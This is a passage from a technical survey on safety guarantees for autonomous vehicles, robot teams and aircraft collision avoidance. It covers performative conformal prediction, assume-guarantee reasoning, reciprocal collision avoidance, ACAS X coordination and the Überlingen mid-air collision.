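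The limit applies only to the traffic model that produced the runs and does not cover drivers outside that model, however large N is. For example, Prebet and colleagues' highway controller had no crashes in its ordinary simulator runs, but the verifier found unsafe choices.

Developers can also train an adversary to search for failures. One reproducible crash within the permitted set disproves a claim that the controller is always safe there, whatever its average record. If the search finds nothing, a different adversary or one with more training might still find a failure. The search also doesn't produce a failure rate, because the adversary doesn't sample situations at random. A search that finds nothing is more informative if developers report how long the adversary trained, whether it had access to the controller's internal calculations, and whether the same method finds faults planted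 on purpose. By contrast, a certificate that meets the robust condition covers every permitted opponent, including those that no adversary has yet discovered.

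## Statistical guarantees when the controller changes the data

Conformal prediction can bound errors without the limits on people's actions that certificates require or the account of people's goals that game models require. But the bounds hold only if new encounters resemble the recorded ones, and a new controller can break that condition by changing how people behave.

### An error bound that changes the errors

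Suppose software predicts a pedestrian's path and the car stays at least a distance r, the safety radius, from that path. Engineers record many encounters, find the prediction error that 90% of them stay within, and use it as r. The new radius changes how the car drives, the pedestrian reacts to the new driving, and her reaction changes the prediction errors.

An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose she strays further from the predicted path when the car passes closer, so that the 90% error in metres is

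T(r) = 1 − 0.25r.

A cautious car with r = 2 metres produces a 90th-percentile error of 0.5 metres. If the engineers then set r to 0.5 metres, the car passes closer and the 90th-percentile error rises to 0.875 metres. The new radius is too small, even though the engineers recorded the data and calculated the error correctly.

They could recalibrate after every change. The radius would then go from 0.5 to 0.875, 0.781, 0.805 and 0.799, and settle at 0.8. This is a fixed point because a radius of 0.8 causes a 90% error of 0.8. Before that, every second radius, starting with 0.5, is smaller than the error it causes.

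Recalibration can also fail to settle. If T(r) = 1.8 − 1.25r, the fixed point is again 0.8, but a radius that starts at 0.9 goes to 0.675, 0.956 and 0.605, moving further from 0.8 each time. In this example, recalibration settles only if a change in the radius causes a smaller change in the errors.

### Performative prediction

The fixed-point idea comes from research on machine learning. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely and so helps to fulfil the prediction. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that other predictions make themselves wrong.

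Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. Retraining picks the model that would have done best on the data its predecessor caused:

θ(t+1) = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ(t)).

Here ℓ is the loss, which measures how wrong the model is. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that results from its use produces the same model.

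Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if people's reactions are weak enough. They measure the strength of reactions by a number ε, which is the most the data distribution can shift when the model's parameters θ change by one unit. The size of a shift is the average distance that probability has to move to turn the old distribution into the new one. Retraining converges if ε is below a threshold that depends on the loss function. The threshold is higher if the loss curves steeply around its minimum, because the best model then changes less when the data change.

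A stable model is not necessarily the best one. In a biased-coin example, the stable parameter is μ/(1 − ε), but the most accurate one is μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, these are 0.222 and 0.25. Similarly, a stable safety radius correctly describes the errors it causes, but a different radius might lead to better encounters.

There may also be no stable model. In another example, the outcome is 0 if the model predicts at least 1/2 and 1 if it predicts less, so retraining makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of learning algorithms reaches stability however people react. Since no single model is stable in the threshold example, this result must use a looser kind of stability, such as the stability of a mixture of models.

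These theorems describe the end result of retraining, which is enough for a bank that can absorb some losses along the way. But a car operates around people with every version of its software, so each version needs its own guarantee.

### Carrying a guarantee over to the next controller

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues provide a guarantee for each new version by adding an allowance for people's reactions before it goes into use. In each episode of their method, the car drives the same plan many times from the same starting situation. The error for one run is the largest distance, at any moment, between the pedestrian's predicted and actual positions. All paths that stay within r of the prediction form a tube, and the planner looks for the plan that best meets its objective while staying safe for every path in the tube. A collision is therefore possible only if the pedestrian leaves the tube.

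An update has four steps:

1. **Calibrate.** Sort the errors from the current episode and take a high-ranking one, q. With 1,000 runs and a 90% target, the method takes the 939th smallest error instead of the 900th. The extra 39 places allow for an unlucky sample and give 95% confidence that q is large enough.
2. **Limit the reaction.** Assume that if no action in the car's plan changes by more than Δ, her path moves by at most cΔ, given the same private randomness.
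3. **Add the allowance.** Any run with an error of at most q under the old plan has an error of at most q + cΔ under the new one. At least 90% of runs therefore stay within q + cΔ.
4. **Solve for the new radius.** The allowance depends on the new plan, which depends on the new radius. Assume that changing the radius by one metre changes the car's actions by at most L. The errors can then change by at most κ = cL metres for each metre of radius, so the new radius has to satisfy r_new ≥ q + κ|r_new − r_old|.

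If the gain κ is below 1, the smallest solution is

r_new = (q + κ r_old)/(1 + κ) if q ≤ r_old,

r_new = (q − κ r_old)/(1 − κ) if q > r_old.

In the example with T(r) = 1 − 0.25r, the true gain is 0.25. Starting from r = 2 and q = 0.5, the formula gives (0.5 + 0.5)/1.25 = 0.8, which is the fixed point. If the engineers know only that the gain is at most 0.5, successive updates give radii of 1.0, 0.83 and 0.81. The radius approaches 0.8 from above and is always at least as large as the errors it causes.

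A computer can also search for the smallest valid radius without assuming a value for L. This takes more computation because the computer has to make a new plan for every radius it tries.

The theorem guarantees, with 95% confidence over the recorded data, that the next plan is safe in at least 90% of runs. It applies to every episode, including those before the radius settles. But each episode has a 5% chance of a bad sample, and over 20 episodes these chances could add up to 100%, so the theorem does not guarantee that all 20 radii are valid. Using a slightly higher-ranked error, the 955th instead of the 939th, raises the confidence to 99.75% per episode, which is enough for 95% over all 20.

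The guarantee also requires the planner to find a plan. If the radius is too large, there may be no plan, which is the freezing robot problem again.

### A pedestrian who steps away

The method's main test uses the simulated pedestrian described earlier, who walks steadily and moves away from a nearby car. The prediction software deliberately omits this reaction. The car must stay at least 0.8 from her (the simulation has no stated unit of length), and the target is 90%.

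With the full method, the radius started large and settled near 0.78, and the plans improved on the controller's objective. Safety and tube coverage, the share of runs in which the other agent stays inside the tube, both stayed at the target. With only one calibration, the radius was about 0.54 and tube coverage fell to nearly zero. Recalibrating every episode without the allowance also brought coverage close to zero at first, but it recovered once the radius stopped changing.

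A modest change in driving can probably cause a drop from 90% to nearly zero because the errors are almost the same in every run. The random part of her steps adds up to a standard deviation of only about 0.11 in each direction over the whole journey, and the rest of the error comes from the missing reaction. If the car passes a little closer, it pushes her a little further in every run, so nearly all the errors cross the bound together.

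Low tube coverage does not mean frequent collisions. The pedestrian would have to stray towards the car by more than the tube's radius to get within 0.8 of it, and in this example she strays away from it. The one-time method lost its guarantee, but its errors were mostly in a harmless direction. A real pedestrian might speed up to cross first, and errors of the same size could then put her in the car's path.

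### Five drones and a gain of 0.6

In a second test, the drone under test flew among five others. It began with a radius of 8 metres and a gain of 0.6, and the first episode gave an error bound of about 1.31 metres. The formula then gives

(1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 ≈ 3.82 metres,

which matches the reported radius. After five updates it was 1.02 metres. This is below 1.31, so the errors themselves must have shrunk, probably because the drone was flying a straighter path that disturbed the others less. The score for progress towards its goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68.

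The test provides little evidence about whether the allowance prevents collisions. No collisions occurred with any of the four methods, because the other drones had learned to avoid them. Drones also had to come within 0.115 metres of each other to collide, so another drone could leave a one-metre tube without coming close to a collision. The allowance mattered mainly because it let the drone reduce its radius without losing the guarantee.

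The gain of 0.6 satisfies the safety rule, which requires κ < 1, but not the convergence theorem, which requires κ < 1/3. The proof shows that, apart from sampling error, each episode multiplies the distance from the fixed point by at most 2κ/(1 − κ). For κ = 0.6 this factor is 3, so the bound does not rule out the radius drifting away. But the factor applies only when the radius has to grow. While the radius shrinks, the factor is 2κ/(1 + κ) = 0.75, which helps explain why it settled anyway.

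The test combines the five drones in a way that weakens its guarantee. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues compute a separate 90% bound for each drone and use the largest. Each drone stays inside its tube with probability at least 90%, but the chance that all five do so could be as low as 50%. To guarantee 90% for all five, each bound would need to hold with probability 98%. With their formula, that would take more than 3,700 runs per episode, and they used 200. Measured tube coverage still stayed above 90%.

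### Two robots, then three

Binny and Dixit also recalibrate repeatedly, but they add no allowance for reactions. In their simulations, robots that steer like cars start on a circle and head for goals roughly opposite. Each robot plans around its predictions of the others. The robot under test begins with no safety margin. After each round, it recalibrates and moves its bound most of the way to the new one.

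They prove that this converges if the bound's sensitivity to behaviour, multiplied by behaviour's sensitivity to the bound, is less than 1. The safety guarantee applies only at the fixed point. In the first round with two robots, 42.5% of encounters ended in a collision. Such collisions are harmless in a simulator, but they rule out calibrating a car this way on a street.

They tested four methods in 200 encounters each. The bound should miss at most 15% of positions with two robots and 10% with three.

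| Robots | Method | Collisions | Positions outside the bound | Reached the goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No margin | 43.0% | – | 57.0% |
| 2 | One-time calibration | 0% | 0.3% | 90.5% |
| 2 | Repeated calibration | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% |
| 2 | Repeated calibration and retraining | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97.0% |
| 3 | No margin | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
| 3 | One-time calibration | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
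| 3 | Repeated calibration | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| 3 | Repeated calibration and retraining | 0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

With two robots, one-time calibration was too cautious. It missed far fewer positions than allowed and caused no collisions, but in almost one encounter in ten the robot failed to reach its goal within 30 seconds, sometimes because the two robots blocked each other. With three robots, all using safety margins, the same method was not cautious enough and missed four times as many positions as allowed. A bound calibrated under the old controller can therefore be too large or too small, so engineers can't correct it by always enlarging it slightly.

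The version that also retrains the prediction software has the best success rates. With three robots, recalibration alone reduced misses from 40.4% to 11.0%, still slightly over the target, but did not raise the success rate, so that improvement came from retraining. With two robots, the difference between 0% and 1.5% collisions is three encounters out of 200 and could easily be chance.

With three robots, recalibration alone also had an unstable fixed point. The procedure stops when the bound changes by less than a set amount, which happened in the fourth round. When Binny and Dixit let it continue, the bounds began to swing again, and they swung more when each update moved further towards the new value. The second round had given better results than the fourth, with 9.8% of positions missed and 89.5% success. A small change between rounds can mean that the process has converged, but it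 can also occur before the bound moves away again.

### When the error is in the machine's own model

The same circularity can arise without any other agents. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, June 2026) applies the method to controllers that use control barrier functions. Such a function h is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. At each moment, the controller considers the actions that a learned model of the machine predicts will keep h from falling too fast, and picks the one closest to its usual action. A margin r allows for errors in the model. Changing r changes the controller's actions, which changes the states the machine visits and therefore the model's errors.

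In one of their examples, calibration makes a safe machine unsafe. The state x has to stay at or above zero. The controller's model has the direction of control backwards, so an action of −0.3 lowers x in the model but raises it in reality. The old controller always applied −0.3, so x rose and every run was safe. Calibration on those runs gives a margin of about 1.34. The new controller tries to keep x up using this margin and the faulty model, so it applies an action of at least 0.84. This pushes the real x below zero in every run. Every run also exceeds the error bound that 90% of the old runs satisfied.

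In another test, a vehicle had to navigate 17 obstacles. One-time calibration gave a margin of 2.25, which covered the model errors in only 66.8% of runs, short of the 90% target. Recalibration without an allowance reached 87.2%. The full method covered 99.8% with a margin of 2.38, only 6% larger than the one-time margin. All three methods avoided every obstacle, so coverage again did not measure safety. With no margin, about three quarters of the runs were unsafe.

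A margin that is too large can also cause trouble. On a drone course with three columns and a corridor, a margin of 2 made the drone try to fly around the whole course. With the one-time margin of 0.67, the drone entered the course and got stuck. The repeated updates reduced the margin enough for the drone to get through safely.

This extension does not require the first controller to be safe, because its guarantee begins with the first update. Allowing an unsafe first controller is reasonable when testing a single machine on a closed course. The extension does not address how people react, since the errors in these tests come from an inaccurate model of the vehicle.

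### Other ways to reuse old data

Engineers can also reweight the old encounters to resemble those the new controller will have. Suppose the old controller braked early in 10% of encounters and the new one will do so in 50%. Each recorded encounter with early braking then gets a weight of 5, and each of the others gets a weight of 5/9. By a standard formula, 100 encounters with these weights provide about as much information as 36 recorded with the new controller. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) uses such weights when the choice of the new controller depends on the recorded data.

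Reweighting cannot help with actions the old controller never took. If the car never braked two metres from the crossing, the data contain no such encounters to weight more heavily. The weights also change only how often each action appears, so they don't account for a regular user of the crossing responding differently to the same braking once she knows the car.

Online adaptive methods adjust the bound during use. A simple version raises it after every miss and lowers it slightly after every success. This requires no theory of how people react, and it also handles changes the controller didn't cause, such as new traffic or fading light. But it guarantees only the long-run average miss rate. With a 10% miss rate, the misses could all occur when the car has no room to respond, which is the pattern an opportunistic driver would produce.

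Other methods prepare for changes that the controller does not cause. *When Environments Shift* (2026) plans for behaviour that differs between training and use because of traffic density, visibility or social norms. A large enough margin can cover these differences because adding it does not make them worse.

Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, which extends the robust update to teams of robots, compare several of these methods by what they guarantee. For a 90% target, the differences are as follows:

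| Method | What it guarantees | When | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time calibration | 90% coverage | Until the controller changes | New encounters like the old ones |
| Reweighting | 90% coverage, averaged over possible data sets | From the first use of the new controller | Old data on everything the new controller does, and correct weights |
| Online adaptation | 90% coverage on average | In the long run | Feedback during use |
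| Repeated calibration (Binny and Dixit) | 90% coverage | After convergence | Weak enough reactions |
| Robust update (Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues) | 90% coverage, with 95% confidence in the data | For each new controller | A known limit on reactions |

Reweighting and the robust update come closest to meeting the requirements of a safety case for a car that will encounter people from its first day in service. The robust update gives the stronger guarantee, but its limit on reactions is hard to establish.

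### How sharply people react

The limit c bounds how far a person's path can move when the car's plan changes by a given amount. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive a formula for c that adds up the reactions at each step and lets every difference grow in later steps. The formula can give very large values. For their simulated pedestrian, if the car never comes closer to her than 1, a difference can grow by 5% per step and c ≈ 52 over 50 steps. The limit would then allow a 0.1 change in the car's speed to move her by 5.2, although the strongest push throughout the journey would move her by only 2.5. Over 200 steps, c would be about 350,000.

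They recognise this problem and suggest estimating the limit from data. Engineers would try a range of radii and measure how quickly the person's path changes with the radius. This works in a simulator, which can replay the same private randomness for each radius. On a street, no two encounters have the same randomness, and the engineers would have to test small radii on people before knowing whether those radii were safe.

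Some reactions have no finite limit. Suppose a pedestrian crosses if the car is at least 4 seconds away and otherwise waits. She crosses if the car is 4.01 seconds away and stays on the pavement if it is 3.99 seconds away. If she walks at 1.4 metres per second, the two paths are 4.2 metres apart after three seconds. An arbitrarily small difference in the car's speed can cause this difference in her path, so no value of c is large enough.

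Recalibration can then cycle indefinitely, as in the threshold example by Perdomo and colleagues. Suppose the software predicts that she will cross. With a radius of 4 metres, the car slows down, she crosses as predicted, and the error is only 0.5 metres. With a radius of 0.5 metres, the car keeps its speed, she waits, and the error is 4 metres. The engineers would alternate between the two radii for as long as they kept recalibrating, and the smaller radius would fail to cover the error every time they used it.

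In a large population, people have different thresholds, so a slight change in the car's speed changes only a few decisions. Binny and Dixit's condition allows for this because it concerns the distribution of behaviour, not one person's path. But the 90% bound can still jump. If 9% of people stray by 4 metres and everyone else by 0.5, the bound is 0.5 metres. If the share rises to 11%, the bound is 4 metres. The bound has then changed by 3.5 metres, while behaviour has changed by an average of 0.07 metres per person. Binny and Dixit argue that, under mild assumptions, the bound changes no faster than behaviour does, but a choice between crossing and waiting violates those assumptions.

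Engineers could handle such choices by making separate predictions for crossing and waiting, and guarding against both until her movement shows which she has chosen. The remaining errors within each case should change more smoothly. However, the car would be more cautious because it has to keep clear of both paths for a while.

### A safe start and many identical encounters

For encounters with other people, the robust update must start from a policy that is already safe. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest starting with a radius large enough to be valid for any permitted policy. The drones had room for a radius of 8 metres, but a car in a city street often does not. A very cautious first policy also gives little information about how people react to ordinary driving, so the first updates depend most heavily on the assumed limit c. Smaller updates need a smaller allowance, which is a good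 reason to introduce new driving software in many small steps.

The method also treats the runs within an episode as independent draws from one distribution. The pedestrian study used 1,000 runs per episode from the same starting situation, or about 20,000 over 20 episodes. A large fleet could perhaps collect that many encounters at one busy crossing, but the people who cross there every day would be learning about the car in the meantime. Perdomo and colleagues likewise assume, explicitly, that using the same model at two different times produces the same distribution of data. The drivers in Mun and colleagues' simulator study violated this assumption within 20 encounters.

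Even if all the assumptions hold, a 90% guarantee is far from what a car needs, and higher targets require much more data. With the formula in the robust update, a 90% target takes at least 150 runs per episode, and a 99.9% target takes about 1.5 million. A more exact calculation that Cherenson and Panagou use requires only 29 runs for 90% and about 3,000 for 99.9%. For a one-in-a-million chance of leaving the tube, the more exact calculation requires about 3 million encounters in the same kind of situation, and the error bound is then the largest recorded error. The allowance for reactions is added to that, and engineers have to collect a fresh set of encounters before each further update.

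## Certifying teams of robots and aircraft that react to each other

In a warehouse or a drone fleet, the other agents are machines, so engineers can choose how they react instead of having to limit, model or measure what they might do, as with a pedestrian. For example, engineers can give a robot a rule for passing others and prove that it follows the rule. Each robot's safety then depends on guarantees about all the others, and a safety proof has to combine these guarantees.

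### Two robots at a doorway

Assume-guarantee reasoning means proving each robot safe under stated assumptions about the others, then proving that the others meet those assumptions. It lets engineers check robots one at a time, which matters because the joint state space of ten robots is far too large to cover with a grid.

Suppose robots A and B approach a narrow doorway from opposite sides. A's maker proves that A never collides if B gives way, and B's maker proves that B never collides if A gives way. Both proofs are correct, but the robots can still crash because neither maker has proved that its own robot gives way.

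The makers might try to repair this with two new promises:

- A gives way at step t if B gives way at step t.
- B gives way at step t if A gives way at step t.

Each robot now promises exactly what the other's promise assumes, so the argument is circular and proves nothing. If both robots drive on, neither has broken its promise, because the condition in it was never met.

A small change makes the circle sound. Give each robot a rule, such as "stop if the other robot is nearer the door, and if you are equally near, the lower serial number goes first". The promises become:

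- A follows its rule at step t if B has followed its rule at every step before t.
- B follows its rule at step t if A has followed its rule at every step before t.

Each robot may break its rule only after the other has broken one. At step 0 there are no earlier steps, so both robots must follow their rules. They must then also follow them at step 1, and so on at every later step. Each robot must also be able to follow its rule without knowing the other's current move, so "Enter unless B is entering now" is not an acceptable rule.

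The argument works for avoiding collisions but not for making progress. If each robot's guarantee is that it will go through once the other has gone, both can wait forever without violating their guarantees. They are safe, but their reach-avoid probability is zero. The serial numbers in the rule above prevent this deadlock.

Real robots sometimes break their rules. Suppose a collision can happen only after a robot breaks a rule, and robot i does so during a shift with probability at most ε_i. Then the probability of a collision during the shift is at most the sum of the ε_i, even if the failures are correlated, for example because the robots share a software bug. With 100 robots and ε_i = 0.001 for each, the bound is 10%.

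### Half the correction each

The best-known rule for sharing the work is optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, by Jur van den Berg and colleagues. Each robot checks whether the two would collide within the next few seconds if both kept their present velocities, v_A and v_B. If so, it finds u, the smallest change in their relative velocity that would prevent the collision. Let n be the direction of u. The new velocities must then satisfy

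(v_A′ − v_A) · n ≥ |u|/2 and (v_B′ − v_B) · (−n) ≥ |u|/2.

Adding the two conditions shows that the relative velocity changes by at least |u| in the direction n. The dangerous relative velocities form a convex set, so a change at least this large in that direction always moves the relative velocity out of the set. The circular reasoning is sound because each condition depends only on the robot's own new velocity and on what both robots can already see.

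Sharing the correction also keeps the robots from swerving back and forth. If each robot made the whole correction, both would swerve too far, find their old courses clear, return to them and be on course to collide again.

This rule lets robots change velocity instantly. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, allow for limited acceleration by using control barrier functions. For every pair of robots they require

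distance − (closing speed)² / (2(α_A + α_B)) ≥ D,

where α_A and α_B are the hardest accelerations the robots can manage and D is the smallest safe distance. The fraction is the distance the pair needs to bring its closing speed to zero if both brake fully.

Two robots with equal limits each make half the correction. Otherwise, A's share is α_A/(α_A + α_B), so a robot whose limit is four times its neighbour's makes 80% of the correction. Wang and colleagues tested the method on a Magellan Pro robot and three Khepera III robots. In one version, the robots estimate their neighbours' limits from measurements instead of knowing them in advance, but the proof still requires every robot to make its share of the correction.

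### When one robot does nothing

Suppose two robots drive straight at each other at 2 metres per second. Each can brake at 2 metres per second squared, and they touch when their centres are 0.5 metres apart. Their closing speed is 4 metres per second, so the smallest permitted distance is

0.5 + 4² / (2 × (2 + 2)) = 2.5 metres.

If both brake fully from there, each travels one metre and they stop just as they would touch.

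Suppose B's software has crashed and B keeps going. A brakes as hard as it can from 2.5 metres, as its certificate requires. They collide after 0.59 seconds at a closing speed of 2.8 metres per second, about 70% of their initial closing speed.

A could take full responsibility by leaving B's braking out of the formula. The required distance becomes

0.5 + 4² / (2 × 2) = 4.5 metres.

The braking distance has doubled from two metres to four. If A keeps the old distance of 2.5 metres, it has to limit the closing speed to 2.8 metres per second instead of 4. It also needs space behind it, because if B keeps coming, A has to reverse until it is backing away at B's speed, perhaps towards a third robot.

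Even this covers only the case where B holds its speed. If B accelerates towards A at 2 metres per second squared, it cancels A's braking completely, so no distance is large enough until B reaches its top speed. Guarding against that requires solving a worst-case game, like the one for two aircraft with unknown intentions.

In a crowd, the constraints that keep a robot from hitting its neighbours can conflict, leaving no acceleration that satisfies them all. *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (2025) has robots bid for the job of avoiding each collision, which goes to the robot that can do it most easily. This removes redundant constraints and makes it easier to find a permitted action in dense traffic. But it depends on cooperation even more than splitting responsibility equally does, because a robot that loses the auction may do nothing to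 avoid the collision, relying on the winner instead.

### Certificates trained among copies

*Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates* (2021) trains neural networks to serve as both the controller and the barrier function. Each robot needs to observe only its neighbours, so the method can handle large teams. A robot's barrier condition still depends on how those neighbours move, and in training they run the controller being learned. The certificate is therefore evidence about a team that runs this controller, and a robot with different software may move in ways that neither network encountered in training.

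Cherenson and Panagou allow more varied teams, with several classes of robot, such as drones and ground vehicles. Each class has its own policy, sensors and safety margin, and all robots within a class run the same policy.

### One score for each mission

Robots on the same mission affect each other's errors, so those errors are not independent data. Separate bounds for each robot, like those in the quadcopter study, also give a much weaker guarantee for the whole team.

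Cherenson and Panagou solve this by giving each class one score per mission. A robot's score is its largest error during the mission. If the class has five robots and the designers allow one to exceed its bound, the mission score is the fourth smallest of the five scores. Whenever the mission score is within the bound, at least four robots stayed within it, even if their errors are correlated.

The method needs more missions as a result. Three hundred missions with five robots provide 300 data points instead of 1,500. The guarantee is also weaker for any single robot. If 90% of missions keep at least four of five robots within the bound, a robot picked at random is guaranteed only a 72% chance of being within it (0.9 × 4/5).

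A change in one class's margin can alter the errors of every class. For example, more cautious drones may force the ground vehicles beneath them to take a different route. The rule for updating a single robot's margin therefore becomes, for the margin r_c of each class c,

r_c(new) ≥ q_c + κ_c × (size of the change in all the margins together).

As before, q_c is the recorded error bound and κ_c is the limit on reactions. If no set of margins satisfies this condition for every class, the team returns to its initial margins, which must already be known to be safe.

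The three demonstrations are all simulations:

| | Carrying a load | Formation among obstacles | Tracking a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Three light and three heavy drones | Three ground vehicles and three drones | Five ground vehicles and five drones |
| Error covered by the margin | Lifting force | Acceleration | Estimated target position |
| Missions per update | 500 | 300 | 300 |
| Sensitivity κ for the two classes | 0.106 and 0.324 | 9.4 and 10.3 | 1.6 and 11.6 |
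| Missions within the bound (target 90%) | 99.9% and 96.1% | Above 90% for both | Above 90% for both |

In the load-carrying test, the margins for the light and heavy drones both started at 1.5 newtons. After five rounds, the light drones' margin had fallen to 0.16 and the heavy drones' only to 1.48. Each mission's largest height error averaged 7.7 centimetres with the margins and 10.5 without, although the typical error rose slightly with them. The paper also reports 0% coverage without a margin, which is true by definition because any error exceeds a margin of zero.

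In the formation test, coverage fell below 90% after the first update when the allowance for reactions was left out, and more robots hit obstacles. Cherenson and Panagou also let each robot calibrate its own margin. Because each robot's calculation ignored changes in the others, the drones' coverage fell below the target after the fifth update.

The sensitivities are the weakest part of the evidence. Cherenson and Panagou derived them only for the load-carrying drones, using known limits on every source of force error. They then ran pairs of missions with the same randomness and different margins, and every measured reaction was below the derived limit. For the other two tests, they only stated values for κ.

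Those values are also large enough to restrict the method severely. As with a single robot, a margin can grow only if the sensitivity is below 1, so with κ = 10.3 the method can't gradually enlarge a margin that has become too small. If the recorded errors ever exceed the current margin, the inequality has no solution and the team has to go back to its initial margins. The method can reduce an overcautious margin, but each update shrinks it by less than a tenth of its distance from q_c.

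### How aircraft agree on who climbs

Large airliners have for decades carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which coordinates how they avoid each other. It tracks nearby aircraft through their radio transponders. If two aircraft are about to come too close, it tells one pilot to climb and the other to descend.

TCAS follows a complicated set of handwritten rules. In a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Kochenderfer (2010) proposed that engineers instead model how aircraft and pilots behave, and let a computer find the best advice. This approach led to ACAS X. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022) added two versions, Xa and Xo, to the international standards. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) has new sections on Xu and sXu, which are for uncrewed aircraft.

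*Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar, 2013), a thesis sponsored by the FAA's TCAS office, describes the model used during development. Every second, the intruding aircraft receives a random vertical acceleration, drawn independently from the same normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 3 feet per second squared. The response of the pilot in the aircraft giving the advice is also random, with a one-in-six chance each second of starting to follow a first advisory. The computer balances penalties for near collisions and unnecessary alerts, and stores the results for about 15 million states.

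An intruder with its own collision avoidance system doesn't fit this model. In 25 seconds, the model's random accelerations move an aircraft off its straight path by about 220 feet (one standard deviation), equally often up or down. A pilot ordered to descend at 1,500 feet per minute who responds after five seconds will be about 460 feet lower 25 seconds after the order. The direction of the intruder's movement also depends on what the first aircraft is doing.

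ACAS X deals with this mostly outside the model, by radio. An aircraft that decides to climb sends the other a "do not climb" message. If both choose the same direction at once, their transponder addresses break the tie, as the serial numbers did at the doorway. The aircraft with the lower address keeps its choice and the other must change. If the aircraft with the higher address chose first, the one with the lower address adapts.

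Asmar tested this in about 1.3 million simulated encounters. The risk ratio is the probability of a near collision with the systems on board divided by the probability without them. A near collision means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

| Pair of aircraft | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Both ACAS X, no coordination | 5.3% |
| Both ACAS X, coordinated | 0.19% |
| The same, but the lower-address pilot ignores advice | 2.7% |
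| The same, but the higher-address pilot ignores advice | 2.2% |
| Both TCAS | 0.25% |
| Both TCAS, but the lower-address pilot ignores advice | 5.8% |

Coordination cut the risk by a factor of almost 30, but one unresponsive pilot raised the risk to about half its uncoordinated level. A pilot who responded two seconds late raised the coordinated risk from 0.19% to about 0.5%.

Running the same software on both aircraft was not enough to coordinate them. Asmar tried a version without "do not climb" messages, in which the two computers used their table so that they would always pick opposite directions if both had exact information about the encounter. The risk ratio was 0.9% with perfect information but rose to 3.5% with realistic sensors, because each computer received slightly different data about the encounter.

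Asmar also recomputed the table on the assumption that the other aircraft has ACAS X and that its pilot follows the advice. This lowered the risk by 6.5% when both aircraft had ACAS X and both pilots followed its advice. But it raised the risk by 8% to 25% in encounters with aircraft that had no collision avoidance system, and by about 11% when the other pilot ignored the advice. Asmar recommends keeping the original table, which assumes no cooperation, and adding the radio messages, so that the table still offers some protection when coordination fails.

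The right action for one aircraft can depend on the equipment in another. When three aircraft meet, one may receive "do not climb" from one neighbour and "do not descend" from another. The only advice left is to fly level between them. That works if both neighbours are following their own systems' advice to move away. If one has no such system, flying level may cause a collision, so ACAS X withholds this advice when an unequipped aircraft is too close in height and not moving away fast enough.

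### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft, both equipped with TCAS, were flying at 36,000 feet near Lake Constance. The official account of their collision is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

At 21:34:49, an air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, as they began to descend, they received a TCAS order to climb, and the Boeing's crew received one to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out the order to climb, and the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction. The aircraft collided at 21:35:32 at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

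Each aircraft had descended 1,110 feet, so if either had stayed level, they would have passed more than 1,000 feet apart. The controller's plan and the TCAS plan were each safe if everyone followed it. The BFU notes that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The TCAS plan would also have worked if the Tupolev had climbed.

Nobody had made sure that crews would follow TCAS advisories, as the system assumes. An ICAO annex warned pilots not to manoeuvre against an advisory, but the Tupolev's operations manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important protection against collisions. The BFU lists incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the causes. The controller was also outside the coordination scheme, since TCAS did not send its advisories to the ground. He missed the Boeing crew's report of their descent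 because another aircraft was calling at the same time.

One way to repair a failure like this is to make the assumption true through rules and training, and the BFU concludes that pilots must always follow an advisory. Another way is to make the system depend less on the assumption. If TCAS had detected the Tupolev's descent and switched the Boeing's advice from "descend" to "climb", the aircraft could have moved apart.

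The version of TCAS on both aircraft could reverse its advisories, but did not do so that night. MIT Lincoln Laboratory describes a class of such events, in which one of two coordinated aircraft moves against its advisory and the other's advisory does not reverse in time. Monitoring by the FAA and Eurocontrol led to a proposal to change the reversal rules, which the laboratory analysed in a 2009 report.

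Asmar's tests of unresponsive pilots cover only part of this danger. His simulated pilots ignore their advice and carry on as before, while the Tupolev's crew did the opposite of what TCAS advised. A pilot who does that removes the separation that the other aircraft's maneuver would create, so the risk is probably higher than the 2% to 3% in his tests.

### Changing one member of the team

A certificate for one robot applies to a mixed fleet only to the extent that the other robots meet its assumptions. Even when they do, an acceptable overall risk can hide new problems. When Asmar paired an ACAS X aircraft with a TCAS one, the risk ratio was 0.21% or 0.26%, depending on which had the lower address. The ratio for two TCAS aircraft was 0.25%, so replacing one TCAS with ACAS X raised the overall risk slightly or not at all. But with ACAS X at the lower address, near collisions that would not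 have happened without a collision avoidance system were almost three times as common as between two TCAS aircraft. Fewer failures to resolve existing conflicts offset this increase. Asmar suggests that the increase may need further investigation.

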